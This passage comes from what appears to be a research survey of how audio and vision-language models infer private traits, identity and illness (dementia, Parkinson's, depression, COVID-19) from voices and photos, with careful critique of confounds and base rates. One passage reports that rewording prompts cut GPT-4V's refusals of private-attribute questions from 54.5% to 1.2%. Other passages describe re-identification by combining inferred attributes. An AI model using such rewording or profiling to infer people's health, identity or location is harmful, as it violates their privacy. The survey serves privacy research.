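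The wrist and waist scores are harder to believe. One specialised design scored between 51% and 54% on wrist circumference for every kind of sound, but speech and footsteps on stairs are unlikely to contain equal information about wrist size. The classifiers may have learned the typical wrist size from the training data and predicted values close to it. On shoulder width, the fine-tuned model scored 25%, lower than the 35% or so that MiMo-Audio scored from every kind of sound.

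The 34% score for predicting region from claps and footsteps is well above random guessing, even though these sounds carry no accent. The model may have used differences between regions in phones, floors or rooms. The same confound could also have raised the score from speech.

Age and education leak mainly from speech and singing, the recordings that contain words. Participants chose their own topics and songs, and a choice of song can reveal a lot about someone's age. The study has no transcript-only control to separate what participants said or sang from how their voices sounded.

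### Identity from speech and from a cough

He and his colleagues also trained three speaker-verification systems and gave them at most three seconds of each clip. The best equal error rate was 0.26% for speech, 1.64% for singing and 20.65% for short vocal sounds. At 20.65%, a search for one person among 1,000 strangers would return about 200 wrong people and miss the right one a fifth of the time. That is too inaccurate to identify anyone on its own, but it would shorten a list of suspects. The test on short sounds was difficult, since the systems may have had to match a person's cough with their sigh.

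The speech result is probably too optimistic for everyday use. Each participant used one phone, so the system could match the phone and the room as well as the voice. *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard recogniser was right on 94.7% of pairs in a test of device changes and 99.3% in a test with same-gender speakers. The pairs in the two tests came from different collections, so the device may not explain the whole difference.

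He and colleagues left claps and footsteps out of the identity test because the vocal tract does not produce them. Claps would have been a useful control, because a system that could match people by their claps almost as well as by their speech would probably be recognising the phone or the room.

### What a zero-shot test misses

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored zero from speech on seven of the 11 attributes. After fine-tuning, it beat the specialised classifiers on eight. The comparison is not quite even, because the classifiers received at most three seconds of each clip and He and colleagues mention no such limit for the language models. But the model's own scores improved a lot after only three passes through the training data.

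Model size doesn't explain the low zero-shot scores. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 43% on gender from speech, half the score of the 3-billion-parameter version. The larger model probably had more trouble producing a usable answer than distinguishing men's voices from women's.

Speaker verification is a clearer case of a model encoding more than it reports. *TS-SP* asked Qwen2-Audio whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker. The model favoured "yes" for every pair, so its answers didn't separate same-speaker pairs from different-speaker ones. But how strongly it favoured "yes" varied, and ranking the pairs by that strength gave an equal error rate of 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

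The form of the question also affects accuracy. When Ren and colleagues sent Kimi-Audio two separate clips and asked whether the speaker was the same, it was right on 64% of pairs in their same-gender test. When they joined the clips with a second of silence and asked how many people were speaking, it was right on 70%. Fine-tuning raised this to 95%. In another test with audiobook recordings, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 62% to 99%.

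### When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one

A higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that the model already had the ability, because the fine-tuning may have taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two cases, eliciting an existing ability and teaching a new one. A model with a latent ability can have the same zero-shot score as a model without it.

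For each training example, the proposed measure takes the model's prediction error when it first sees the example and subtracts the finished model's error on new examples. It then adds up these differences. A low total means the model absorbed little information from the training data. If its performance still improved a lot, it probably already had the ability. *Bits That Count* reports that a single example is sometimes enough to bring that ability out.

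He and colleagues trained on about 113,000 clips and published only the final scores, so we can't apply this test. Scores after training on one, ten and 100 speakers would help. If the gender score jumped after training on one man and one woman, that would suggest that the model could already distinguish men from women in audio and had only learned how to answer.

The effect of training seems to differ by attribute. The model could mostly infer gender already, since it scored 86% zero-shot. For shoe size, it may have learned to combine gender inferred from the audio with the average shoe sizes of Chinese men and women, which would improve its answers without it detecting anything new in the audio. For wrist circumference, the score from claps and footsteps rose from 11% to 41%, as we would expect if the model had mainly learned a typical value.

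Testing on unfamiliar recordings can help too, because a model that has learned the peculiarities of one dataset should do worse on another. On a Chinese collection, the simpler training method in *TS-SP* reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's error rate only from 32% to 16%, compared with the 7% it reached on recordings similar to the training data. The gap is consistent with some dataset-specific learning but not conclusive, because dedicated speaker-recognition systems also lose accuracy on new kinds of recordings.

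Whether a model's ability was latent or newly taught matters little to a person whose voice has already leaked, but it matters more to a developer estimating who could misuse the model. An ordinary user may be able to draw out a latent ability with a better question, whereas teaching a new one requires labelled recordings and a way to train the model. Qwen2.5-Omni's weights are public, so anyone with suitable data can train it.

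### A language model that directs an audio model

In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) improved the results without training either of the models they used. In their system, a language model that can't process audio guides an audio language model, checks whether its conclusions fit the other evidence in the recording, and combines findings from several clips of the same person. They designed this to offset the audio model's weaker reasoning and its tendency to invent details in long answers.

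The combined system averaged 86.7 out of 100 on 12 attributes, including age, health, income and marital status. The best audio model averaged 76.9 when questioned directly, and the best language model averaged 69.6 when working only from transcripts and sound descriptions. Removing any one stage lowered the combined system's average by four to seven points. A zero-shot test of a single model can therefore understate what someone could infer by combining two ordinary models.

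The 86.7 is a score on 80 invented people, with partial credit allowed, so it doesn't mean that the system was right about real people 87% of the time. Wang and colleagues took voices from a public collection, assigned each one further attributes at random, and added clips that experts had chosen because they suggested those attributes. If an expert picks a recording because it sounds like a nurse at work, a model's answer of "nurse" matches the expert's judgment. The test doesn't measure how often a real nurse's recordings would contain such a clue.

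The near-perfect score for health, 97.8, may have a similar cause. The patients' speech came from medical datasets, whose recordings could differ from the rest in microphone or room. The combined system also did better on a second set of 40 characters from American television dramas, but writers and actors deliberately make a character's circumstances easy to recognise.

Wang and colleagues tested a defence that mixes speech-like noise into the recordings. It lowered the combined system's average to 46.2. The noise is designed to stop both people and models from understanding the speech, so it could hinder an eavesdropper but would be useless to someone talking to a voice assistant.

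### How weak inferences add up

An attribute that thousands of people share can still help identify someone when combined with other attributes. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) measured this for 72 celebrities, using gender, three age groups, six professions and 29 accents, with nationality as a proxy for accent.

Rahman and colleagues measure group size, k, which is the number of people in the dataset who share a given profile. If three of the 72 people are middle-aged British actresses, each has a k of 3. If a person has a k of 1, anyone who knows the profile can single that person out. The researchers treat a k of at least 5 as acceptable protection.

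| Speakers | True attributes | Attributes inferred from many clips |
|---|---|---|
| Unique (k = 1) | 38.9% | 31.9% |
| k below 5 | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| k below 10 | 72.2% | 80.6% |

The first row represents 28 and 23 people. The inferences came from small classifiers trained for the purpose, not from an audio language model. They correctly classified gender for 99% of the speakers, age group for 83%, accent for 75% and profession for 60%. Their mistakes reduced the number of unique speakers but also moved people out of the larger groups, leaving slightly more people below the threshold of 5.

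A unique profile may not identify a speaker, because the profile can be wrong. Rahman and colleagues simulated an attacker who infers a profile from one clip and looks for the same profile among the 72 known speakers, choosing at random if several match. The attacker failed 72% of the time when the known speakers had their true profiles, but 67% of the time when classifiers had inferred those profiles too. Random guessing would fail 98.6% of the time. Errors can help the attacker because a classifier that misclassifies an Irish speaker as Scottish may do so in every recording. Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson make the same point about tracking in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?*, where they explain that a wrong guess can link two recordings if it is consistent.

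Some of the attack success rates are doubtful. To match a true profile, the attacker must get all four attributes right, so the success rate can't exceed the accuracy for any one of them. With one method of disguising voices, the classifiers identified profession correctly for 26% of speakers, yet the reported success rate was 38%. The calculation may have left out speakers whose profile matched nobody. If so, the success rates for undisguised speech are also too high.

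The small number of candidates also makes people easier to identify. The four attributes allow 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 profiles, far more than the 72 people. In a city of a million, each profile would fit almost 1,000 people on average, although someone with a rare accent and an unusual profession might still stand out.

Expressing the information in bits lets us compare such cases. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one person in a million takes about 20 bits. The 1,044 profiles provide at most about 10 bits. Bäckström, Nguyen and Rech (2025) use this approach in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* to measure how much different features of speech disclose. They found the least identifying information in the distribution of pitch, more in linguistic style, and the most in the vectors that speaker-recognition systems use.

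The bits of information from two attributes add up in full only if the attributes are independent. Gender provides about one bit. If a model has inferred someone's height, weight and shoe size mainly from gender, those three guesses add almost nothing to that bit.

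## Dementia and other illness from speech

Speaking takes breath, precise control of the larynx and mouth, and a plan for the next few words. An illness that interferes with any of these can be audible. HearSay's health test used coughs and laughs made on request and revealed little about such effects, so the better evidence comes from studies of particular illnesses. General audio language models have mostly done poorly when asked for a diagnosis, though classifiers trained on their internal vectors do much better. Many of the high scores in this field depend on what patients say, or on how researchers recruited and recorded them, rather than on how the illness sounds.

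### How illness changes speech

People with dementia often have trouble finding words. They pause more, repeat and correct themselves, and use a smaller vocabulary. Depression can make speech slower and quieter, with less variation in pitch. Parkinson's disease impairs control of the speech muscles, so the vocal folds vibrate less regularly. Researchers measure this as jitter, the variation in length from one vibration to the next, and shimmer, the variation in strength. People with Parkinson's may also slur consonants, speak in a monotone and struggle to repeat syllables quickly and evenly. Lung disease leaves less breath for each phrase and can add coughs and wheezes.

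Each of these signs can have more than one cause. A tired person may speak slowly and flatly, and someone with a cold may be hoarse. Voices also change with normal ageing, especially after 60, when many people are first assessed for dementia.

### Asking Qwen2-Audio about cognition

Shahin, Ahmed and Epps (2025), in *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM*, tested whether Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio could distinguish people with impaired cognition from people without it. The model's broad audio training had included recognising emotion and estimating age, but the researchers did not train it for this task.

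The first dataset, TAUKADIAL, has 507 recordings of people aged 61 to 87 describing pictures in English or Mandarin. Of these, 285 come from people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline that is noticeable but less severe than dementia. The second, PROCESS, has 157 English speakers, about half of them with mild impairment or dementia. All the speakers described a picture, named as many animals as they could in a minute, and did the same with words beginning with P.

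The researchers wrote five kinds of prompt. The direct prompt asked only for a classification. The contextual prompt explained that an elderly person was describing a picture for a clinician, and the informative prompt added the speaker's age, gender and language. The last two told the model to transcribe the speech internally and analyse both sound and words before answering, one without the context and one with it. ChatGPT then produced five wordings of each prompt. The table shows recall on TAUKADIAL, averaged over the two classes, for the best wording of each kind. Guessing would score 50%.

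| Prompt | All | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.2% | 50.1% | 53.9% |
| Contextual | 57.5% | 54.6% | 60.9% |
| Informative | 53.2% | 50.5% | 56.0% |
| Transcribe and analyse | 51.6% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Transcribe and analyse, with context | 53.3% | 52.0% | 57.2% |

Most of these figures are what guessing would produce. Shahin and colleagues chose the best wording using the same recordings and their labels, so a fair comparison is the best of five attempts at labelling all 507 recordings by coin toss, which would average about 52.6%. The direct prompt's macro-F1 was 43%, which suggests that the model gave most speakers the same answer. The prompts may have contributed by calling the healthy class "Normal Cognitive Decline", which is confusing because these speakers' cognition has not declined.

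The contextual prompt did better, particularly in Mandarin. Shahin and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen2-Audio was trained on a lot of Mandarin. But the speakers in the two languages were different people, so differences between the groups could also explain it.

For a fairer comparison with supervised systems, Shahin and colleagues chose the prompt wordings on the training part of TAUKADIAL. A majority vote of five prompts then scored 59% on the test part. Seven baseline classifiers, trained on the same kind of recordings, scored between 46% and 59.2%. The researchers conclude that the untrained model performs comparably to supervised methods. This is true of these baselines, but they scored close to chance. The test part has about 120 recordings, apparently three from each of 40 people. With so few speakers, a model that responded to some irrelevant feature of their voices could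 reach 59% by luck.

On PROCESS, the best score on the picture-description task was 56.3%. The model did better on the two word-listing tasks, and best on listing words beginning with P. The researchers suggest that these tasks bring out long pauses and hesitation. But clinicians score such tests by counting the correct words, which can be done from a transcript. Without a transcript-only control, we can't tell whether the model used the pauses and hesitation or the words themselves.

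### Does reasoning help?

*Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (Wang, Rezaii and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on two datasets. ADReSS is a balanced collection of picture descriptions by people with and without dementia, with 48 people in its test set. LEADS covers more than 300 people with an average age of 57, many with early-onset Alzheimer's disease. The model received each recording together with its transcript.

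Their main measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect system scores 1.

When asked directly for a diagnosis, Qwen2.5-Omni had an AUC of 0.476 on ADReSS. The researchers calculated this from the probabilities the model assigned to each diagnosis, so evasive or badly formatted answers can't explain the low score. A small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, with the model itself unchanged, had an AUC of 0.889. On LEADS, the model's own AUC was higher, at 0.770, though it varied widely between subsets of the data. The classifier's AUC there was 0.944.

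To test reasoning, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each patient's diagnosis and had it write an explanation for it. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni to produce similar explanations, then trained it further by rewarding correct answers. Finally, they fed a classifier the internal vectors that Qwen2.5-Omni produced while processing its own explanation.

| Trained on | Tested on | Classifier without explanations | Classifier with explanations |
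|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS | ADReSS | 0.889 | 0.936 |
| LEADS | LEADS | 0.944 | 0.913 |
| ADReSS | LEADS | 0.775 | 0.853 |
| LEADS | ADReSS | 0.782 | 0.823 |

Reasoning helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, but it made the classifier more reliable when trained on either dataset and tested on the other. These cross-dataset results were still below what the same method achieved when trained and tested on the same dataset. A system that combined a text model with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, without a large language model, did about as well on ADReSS, with an AUC of 0.941.

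The explanations are less trustworthy than the scores. For LEADS, Gemini wrote its explanations from transcripts alone to protect the patients' privacy, so it had no audio to support any claims about tone. Wang and colleagues warn that a model's reasoning may contain invented evidence and that clinicians should not take it as a faithful account of the diagnosis. Predictions were most often right when the explanation mentioned repeated words or self-corrections, and least often when it mentioned how coherent the story was.

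### Words and voice

A picture-description test gives evidence from both a patient's words and how they say them. A patient may leave out half the scene and pause for five seconds before the word "sink". A transcript shows the omission, but most transcripts don't record the pause. Three 2026 studies trained systems on sound alone, text alone and both.

| Study and test | Sound alone | Transcript alone | Both |
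|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, dementia, ADReSS | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues, cognitive impairment, LEADS | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Huang and colleagues, cognitive impairment | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Zhang and colleagues, stages of Alzheimer's | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Zhang and colleagues, stages of Parkinson's | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

All figures are AUCs, but the studies disagree about which source is more informative. One reason is that the sound of a recording includes the words as well as the voice, and speech encoders capture both. The recordings behind the low sound scores in the first two rows must therefore contain the information, since transcripts of similar recordings yield 0.85 or more. The model's vectors, or the small classifier that used them, failed to make it usable.

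Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used vectors from Qwen models in *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*. They first removed silences from the recordings, so long silent pauses, the best-known vocal sign of dementia, can't explain their high score for sound. Other qualities of the voice, the words, or the recording conditions could explain it.

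*Unifying Acoustic Features and Text with Multimodal LLMs for Neurodegenerative Screening* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) reports the largest advantage for sound, but its text-only system had hardly learned the task. That system's average recall over three classes was 33.3%, which a system would also get by giving everyone the same answer. In the data, the 83 healthy people contributed 218 samples, fewer than three each, while the 73 people with Alzheimer's or mild impairment contributed 942, about 13 each. If patients also did a different mix of speaking tasks, a classifier could learn to recognise the tasks instead of signs of illness.

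A text-only model may be able to use paralinguistic cues, such as pauses, if the transcript records them. *Reading between the Lines* (Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues, 2026) gave text-only language models transcripts of clinical interviews with 154 German speakers and asked them to rate the severity of dementia from 0 to 4. With professional human transcripts, a model from the French company Mistral was off by 1.29 points on average. With automatic transcripts that gave the length of each pause in seconds, it was off by 1.17. The two kinds of transcript also differ in other ways, so the pause lengths may not explain the improvement.

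Sending a language model only a transcript would remove some of the evidence of dementia but leave much of it. Disguising the speaker's voice would leave even more, because most disguises preserve both the words and the pauses.

### New datasets

Clinical recordings are scarce and sensitive, so research groups keep reusing the same few collections. The plain classifier from Wang and colleagues fell from 0.944 to 0.775 on LEADS when they trained it on ADReSS instead, which suggests how much a score can depend on a single collection.

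Huang and colleagues report a much better result. Their system classified 91.5% of people correctly when trained on ADReSS and tested on a 2021 successor, and 91.7% when the two datasets were swapped. But both datasets come from the same archive, and the speakers in both describe the same picture in English, a kitchen scene known as the Cookie Theft. Switching between these datasets is a smaller change than moving from a clinic to a voice assistant.

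The choice of classifier weakens the result further. Huang and colleagues tried four classifiers, and their headline figure of 92.4% accuracy comes from the neural network, which did best on the test data. It had done worst in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a system on parts of the training data that it has not seen, with 77.0% accuracy against 82% to 85% for the others. Anyone choosing a classifier before seeing the test results would have picked the support vector classifier, which did best in cross-validation. It scored 89.9% on the combined test data but only 66.2% when trained on the first collection and tested on the second.

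A specialised "speech clock" of ageing draws on a larger and more varied sample. It estimates a person's age from hundreds of features of their speech and language, according to Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging* (2026). Among nearly 3,000 Spanish-speaking adults, those whose estimated age was higher than their real age more often had cognitive problems or dementia. They also tended to have worse social and economic circumstances, so the estimates may reflect schooling or poverty as well as ageing. The researchers built the tool for this purpose, so its results don't show that a general voice assistant can do the same. It also needs testing in other languages and over time.

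### Depression

A general language model can find signs of depression in a transcript without special training. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on transcripts of 1,108 primary-care visits. In 253 of these, the patient's answers to a standard questionnaire indicated depression. The model's AUC was 0.774, slightly better than the three systems trained for the task. With only the first 128 tokens of the patient's speech, roughly 100 words, the AUC was 0.675. Transcripts of both speakers worked better than either speaker's words alone, partly because doctors echoed the language of depressed patients.

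Patients at a doctor's office have reason to discuss their sleep and mood, so some of this may come from the symptoms they reported. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, tested that possibility on E-DAIC, a set of 275 recorded interviews in English. They used a language model to separate the passages in which each person talked about symptoms from the rest, then gave both kinds to two classifiers trained to detect depression, one from text and one from sound.

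The text classifier's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher for the passages about symptoms, even though the same people were speaking, so it was responding largely to the topic. Topic is a reasonable basis for detecting depression in an interview that asks about symptoms, but it may indicate little when someone asks an assistant for a recipe. The sound classifier's estimate changed by only 0.004. This result is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the classifier had detected a lasting quality of the depressed voice or that it had learned nothing useful.

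Evidence from other datasets favours the less impressive explanation. Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt a system that combines sound and text and had a macro-F1 of about 0.95 on its original Italian interviews. They then tested its sound component on four other collections without retraining. Its AUC was 0.77 and 0.63 on two Chinese collections, but 0.48 on a third and 0.52 on E-DAIC, about the level of guessing. A text system that was nearly perfect on one Chinese collection also did poorly on two others, so language differences are not the only cause.

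Researchers have adapted audio language models to detect depression, as the title of *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025) indicates. There seems to be no good published test of whether a general audio model, without training for this task, can detect depression from someone's voice when the words don't reveal it. Results from transcripts and tests with actors performing sadness don't answer that question.

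### Parkinson's disease

The evidence on Parkinson's disease separates voice from words much more clearly. *Exploiting Speech LLM Representations for Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Detection* (Giri, Pang and Kawahara, 2026) used recordings of patients and healthy people who spoke Spanish, German or Czech. The speakers held a vowel, repeated syllables quickly or read a text aloud. They didn't choose their own words, so the content could hardly reveal who was ill.

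Four audio language models, including Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, were given speech recordings and asked whether each speaker had Parkinson's. Their average recall over the two classes ranged from 46% to 58%, and most results were within three points of the 50% expected from guessing. Results did not reliably improve when the prompt included written descriptions of 17 acoustic signs, such as jitter, pause length and the regularity of repeated syllables.

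The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors. With all three languages in the training data, the best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.911 on vectors from Qwen2-Audio's encoder and about 0.86 on those from its language model, so some of the information was harder to extract from the language model. Giri and colleagues suggest that signs of illness weaken as the model converts sound into a form suited to language. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, the results for the encoder and language model were almost equally good in this test.

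The results were weaker for a language missing from the training data. When the researchers picked a layer of Qwen2-Audio's encoder using only the training languages, the AUC was 0.702 for Spanish, 0.695 for Czech and 0.598 for German. The best layer reached 0.828 on Spanish after training on German and Czech, but they picked it by its score on the Spanish test. An unsteady vowel should sound much the same in all three languages, so part of the higher score for languages in the training data may reflect how each group made its recordings.

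Parkinson's is thus the clearest example of an illness that these models encode but can't identify when asked. A user who asks Qwen2-Audio whether a voice sounds Parkinsonian will learn almost nothing, but a company with the model's weights and a few hundred labelled recordings could build a somewhat accurate detector. Sending only a transcript would remove most of the evidence of Parkinson's, though not of depression.

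### Lung disease

The available scores for respiratory illness provide little evidence of what a general model can infer from sound alone. In *RespiraMFM*, Siam, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared systems that combine breathing or coughing sounds with written information about the patient's symptoms. The table shows the AUC of their baseline, Qwen2-Audio, and of RespiraMFM, the system they built for the purpose.

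| Illness | Dataset | Qwen2-Audio | RespiraMFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | UK COVID-19 | 0.855 | 0.910 |
| COVID-19 | Coswara | 0.813 | 0.908 |
| COVID-19 | Coughvid | 0.561 | 0.673 |
| Tuberculosis | TBscreen | 0.334 | 0.709 |
| Tuberculosis | CodaTB | 0.527 | 0.689 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | ICBHI | 0.614 | 0.999 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | KAUH | 0.581 | 0.829 |
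| Asthma | KAUH | 0.458 | 0.552 |
| Pneumonia | KAUH | 0.301 | 0.709 |

Qwen2-Audio did well only on two of the three COVID-19 collections. Its score of 0.301 on pneumonia means it ranked healthy people above patients about 70% of the time. This can happen when a cue that accompanies illness in one collection accompanies health in another. Some recordings come from stethoscopes, which pick up crackles in the chest that a phone would miss.

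The highest score, on the UK COVID-19 data, is the least informative because the data include participants' symptoms. A system that reads about a new cough and a fever can score well with little use of the recording. The researchers who first analysed these data had also shown that sound alone could produce a similar score for the wrong reasons.

### The UK study of COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported that they had built an app that could detect the disease from a cough. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 papers with promising results by July 2022, 44 of which reported performance above 0.90.

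As part of the British government's response to COVID-19, researchers collected recordings from 67,842 people in England who had taken a laboratory test. Of these, 23,514 tested positive. Each participant read the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times, and coughed. Everyone read the same sentence, so the wording could not reveal who was infected. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and trained three kinds of classifier.

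The best classifier had an AUC of 0.846 on the spoken sentence when the researchers divided the participants at random into training and test groups. The AUC fell to 0.619 when they tested it on 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched so that each combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and symptoms (such as cough, sore throat, shortness of breath and a runny or blocked nose) was equally common in both groups. Training the classifier on matched participants as well raised the AUC only to 0.635.

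The way the study recruited people explains this. Many participants came through the national Test and Trace service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. Others, who were more often uninfected, came from REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of the population. Infection and symptoms were therefore much more strongly correlated in the study than in the general population. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation at 0.66 among people recruited because of symptoms, compared with 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected. A classifier could score well by separating people who sounded unwell from people who sounded healthy, without detecting anything specific to COVID-19.

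The remaining 0.619 may overstate what the classifier could detect from the audio. Two exploratory checks suggested that some of it came from unmeasured differences, such as unreported symptoms or recording conditions, but the checks were not conclusive.

Coppock and colleagues accept that matching on symptoms removes part of the real effect, since COVID-19 causes coughs. They wanted to find out whether sound adds anything to a questionnaire, so they also simulated a general population in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. In this population, a classifier based on symptoms and demographics had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for one based on sound. Combining them gave a slightly higher AUC of 0.787.

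The study gives little support to the idea that models can diagnose COVID-19 from sound, but it is compatible with models detecting coughs, hoarseness and blocked noses, which people notice too. This matters for privacy because a voice assistant's user has not filled in a questionnaire, and a model that detects that they are unwell has inferred something about their health even if it can't identify the virus.

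### How recruitment, microphones and rooms stand in for disease

The same problem can arise without any difference in symptoms. In an earlier COVID-19 competition, every recording with a sampling rate below 12 kHz came from an infected person. According to *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges*, the collection form at first accepted lower-quality recordings, but its wording left it unclear whether "negative" meant a negative test or no test. The organisers therefore left out the negative recordings from that period and kept the positive ones. A classifier could identify 30 positive cough recordings and 37 positive speech recordings from their missing high frequencies.

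The recording room can be a confound, just as a hospital microphone can. Hospitals have hard floors and humming ventilation and equipment, while a volunteer at home may have a carpet and a quiet street. A speaker-disjoint split doesn't remove either confound. A simple check is to run the classifier on only the silent parts of each recording. If it still separates patients from controls, it is probably using the room or the microphone.

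Some studies are designed to avoid part of the problem. Braun and colleagues recruited their healthy comparison group from the same clinic as their patients, and everyone wore a surgical mask during the interview. This probably made the task harder, but it also makes the score more likely to reflect the illness.

Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 depression studies. At least six of the studies lacked the basic safeguard of keeping people in the training data out of the test data. Another 16 described their methods too poorly for the reviewers to tell.

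### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a developer avoids all these mistakes and builds a detector that flags 80% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of healthy ones (its specificity). This would be considerably better than Qwen2-Audio's results on cognition. Suppose also that 5% of users have the illness.

Among 1,000 users, 50 are ill and 950 are healthy. The detector flags 40 of the ill users and 190 of the healthy ones. Of the 230 people it flags, 40 are ill, so only about 17% of its positive results are right. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p:

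share of positive results that are right = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Most research datasets don't show this effect because about half of their speakers are patients. With 500 ill and 500 healthy people, about 80% of those the same detector flagged would be ill. Qwen2-Audio's best average on TAUKADIAL is in line with a detector that has 59% sensitivity and 59% specificity. At 5% prevalence, only 7% of the people such a detector flagged would be ill, compared with 5% of people picked at random.

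Specificity can also change with the setting. In the simulations by Coppock and colleagues, infected people became harder to identify as more uninfected people had symptoms. A detector tested in summer could wrongly flag many more people in winter, when ordinary colds are common.

Such inferences can harm healthy people. If an employer or insurer acted on the detector's results, 190 of every 1,000 people could lose a job or pay more for insurance because of an illness they don't have. A voice assistant that told users they showed signs of dementia would frighten almost five healthy people for each ill person it alerted. It would also miss ten ill people in every 1,000 users, and they might take the lack of a warning to mean they were healthy.

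Second, an inference too weak for a diagnosis can still be profitable. Illness is about three and a half times as common among the people the detector flags as among users in general. In a service with 10 million users, it would flag 2.3 million people, including 400,000 of the 500,000 who are ill. A company selling a worthless memory supplement could advertise to everyone flagged, even though most are healthy, because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs very little.

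Weak evidence also becomes stronger when combined. The odds of illness start at 1 to 19, and a positive result from this detector multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a second source of equal quality, such as the person's search history, also indicated illness, the odds would be 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%. This calculation assumes the two sources make mistakes independently. A second recording of the same voice would add much less, because someone who naturally speaks slowly and pauses often would probably set off the detector both times.

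## Location and personal traits from ordinary photographs

A photo of an empty bedroom may still contain clues about its occupant, such as a team flag, a university mug or a letter on the desk. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested what general models could infer from such pictures about the people who posted them. The models are old now, but the study covers eight attributes, while many later tests measure only location.

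### Traits of people outside the frame

Tömekçe and colleagues took photos from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, and looked mainly for pictures without people in them. They labelled the photos themselves, using only the image and, where necessary, internet searches. They recorded an attribute only if they could reliably infer it. They then read each poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that didn't fit, which left 554 labels.

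| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% |
| Place in the photo | 92 | 79.3% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% |
| Place of residence | 77 | 87.0% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 77.6% overall, the highest of seven models. The best open model scored 66.4%. The grading was fairly generous, since an answer naming the right country counted as correct even when the label was a city.

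The test contains only attributes that a person had already inferred from the photo, so GPT-4V's 77.6% accuracy doesn't show that it could work out three-quarters of the facts about a random Reddit user. Checking the labels against the comments made them more reliable but also made the test easier. If the researchers had guessed from the furnishings that a bedroom was a woman's, and the comments showed that a man lived there, they would have dropped the label. That would have removed a case that a model relying on the same stereotype would have got wrong. Such exclusions may partly explain the 94.5% accuracy on sex.

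When asked plainly, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the questions and answered only 20.6% correctly. Rewording the prompt reduced refusals to 1.2% and raised accuracy to 76.0%, and adding some guidance on reasoning raised accuracy to 77.6%. Refusals explain only part of the difference, because with the plain prompt the model was right on about 45% of the questions it didn't refuse. An evaluator who used only the plain prompt would have measured about a quarter of the accuracy the model reached with the final one.

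The researchers also let GPT-4V pick three areas of a photo to enlarge. It then identified 64.9% of residences as precisely as the label allowed, up from 58.4%, and 39.1% of the places in the photos, up from 34.8%. These gains amount to five more residences and four more places.

Processing the whole dataset cost $12 and took five minutes, whereas labelling it had taken about 40 hours. But the researchers told the model which attribute to look for in each photo, while they had first had to find out what each photo revealed.

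Of the seven models, those that scored better on a general test of visual reasoning also tended to infer more attributes, so Tömekçe and colleagues expected the risk to grow with each generation. Researchers have since moved from single photos to collections. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a dataset of thousands of annotated photos and a system that compares details across one person's pictures to look for attributes that a single image seldom reveals, including health conditions and psychological traits. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) likewise describes privacy leakage as building up across images. One photo of a pill organiser on a kitchen counter reveals little, but the same organiser in a year's worth of photos suggests long-term treatment.

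### How users discovered o3's ability

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2025), these models can crop and transform images, search the web and run code while they reason. Within days, asking ChatGPT to guess where a photo was taken had become a social media trend. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* suggested that OpenAI had improved this ability by accident.

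Before the release, OpenAI had concluded that neither model reached its "High" threshold in any of the three categories of severe risk it tracked. As with GPT-4o, those categories did not cover inference about users. OpenAI may still have tested how well the models could work out where a photo was taken, but the public learned about this ability from users.

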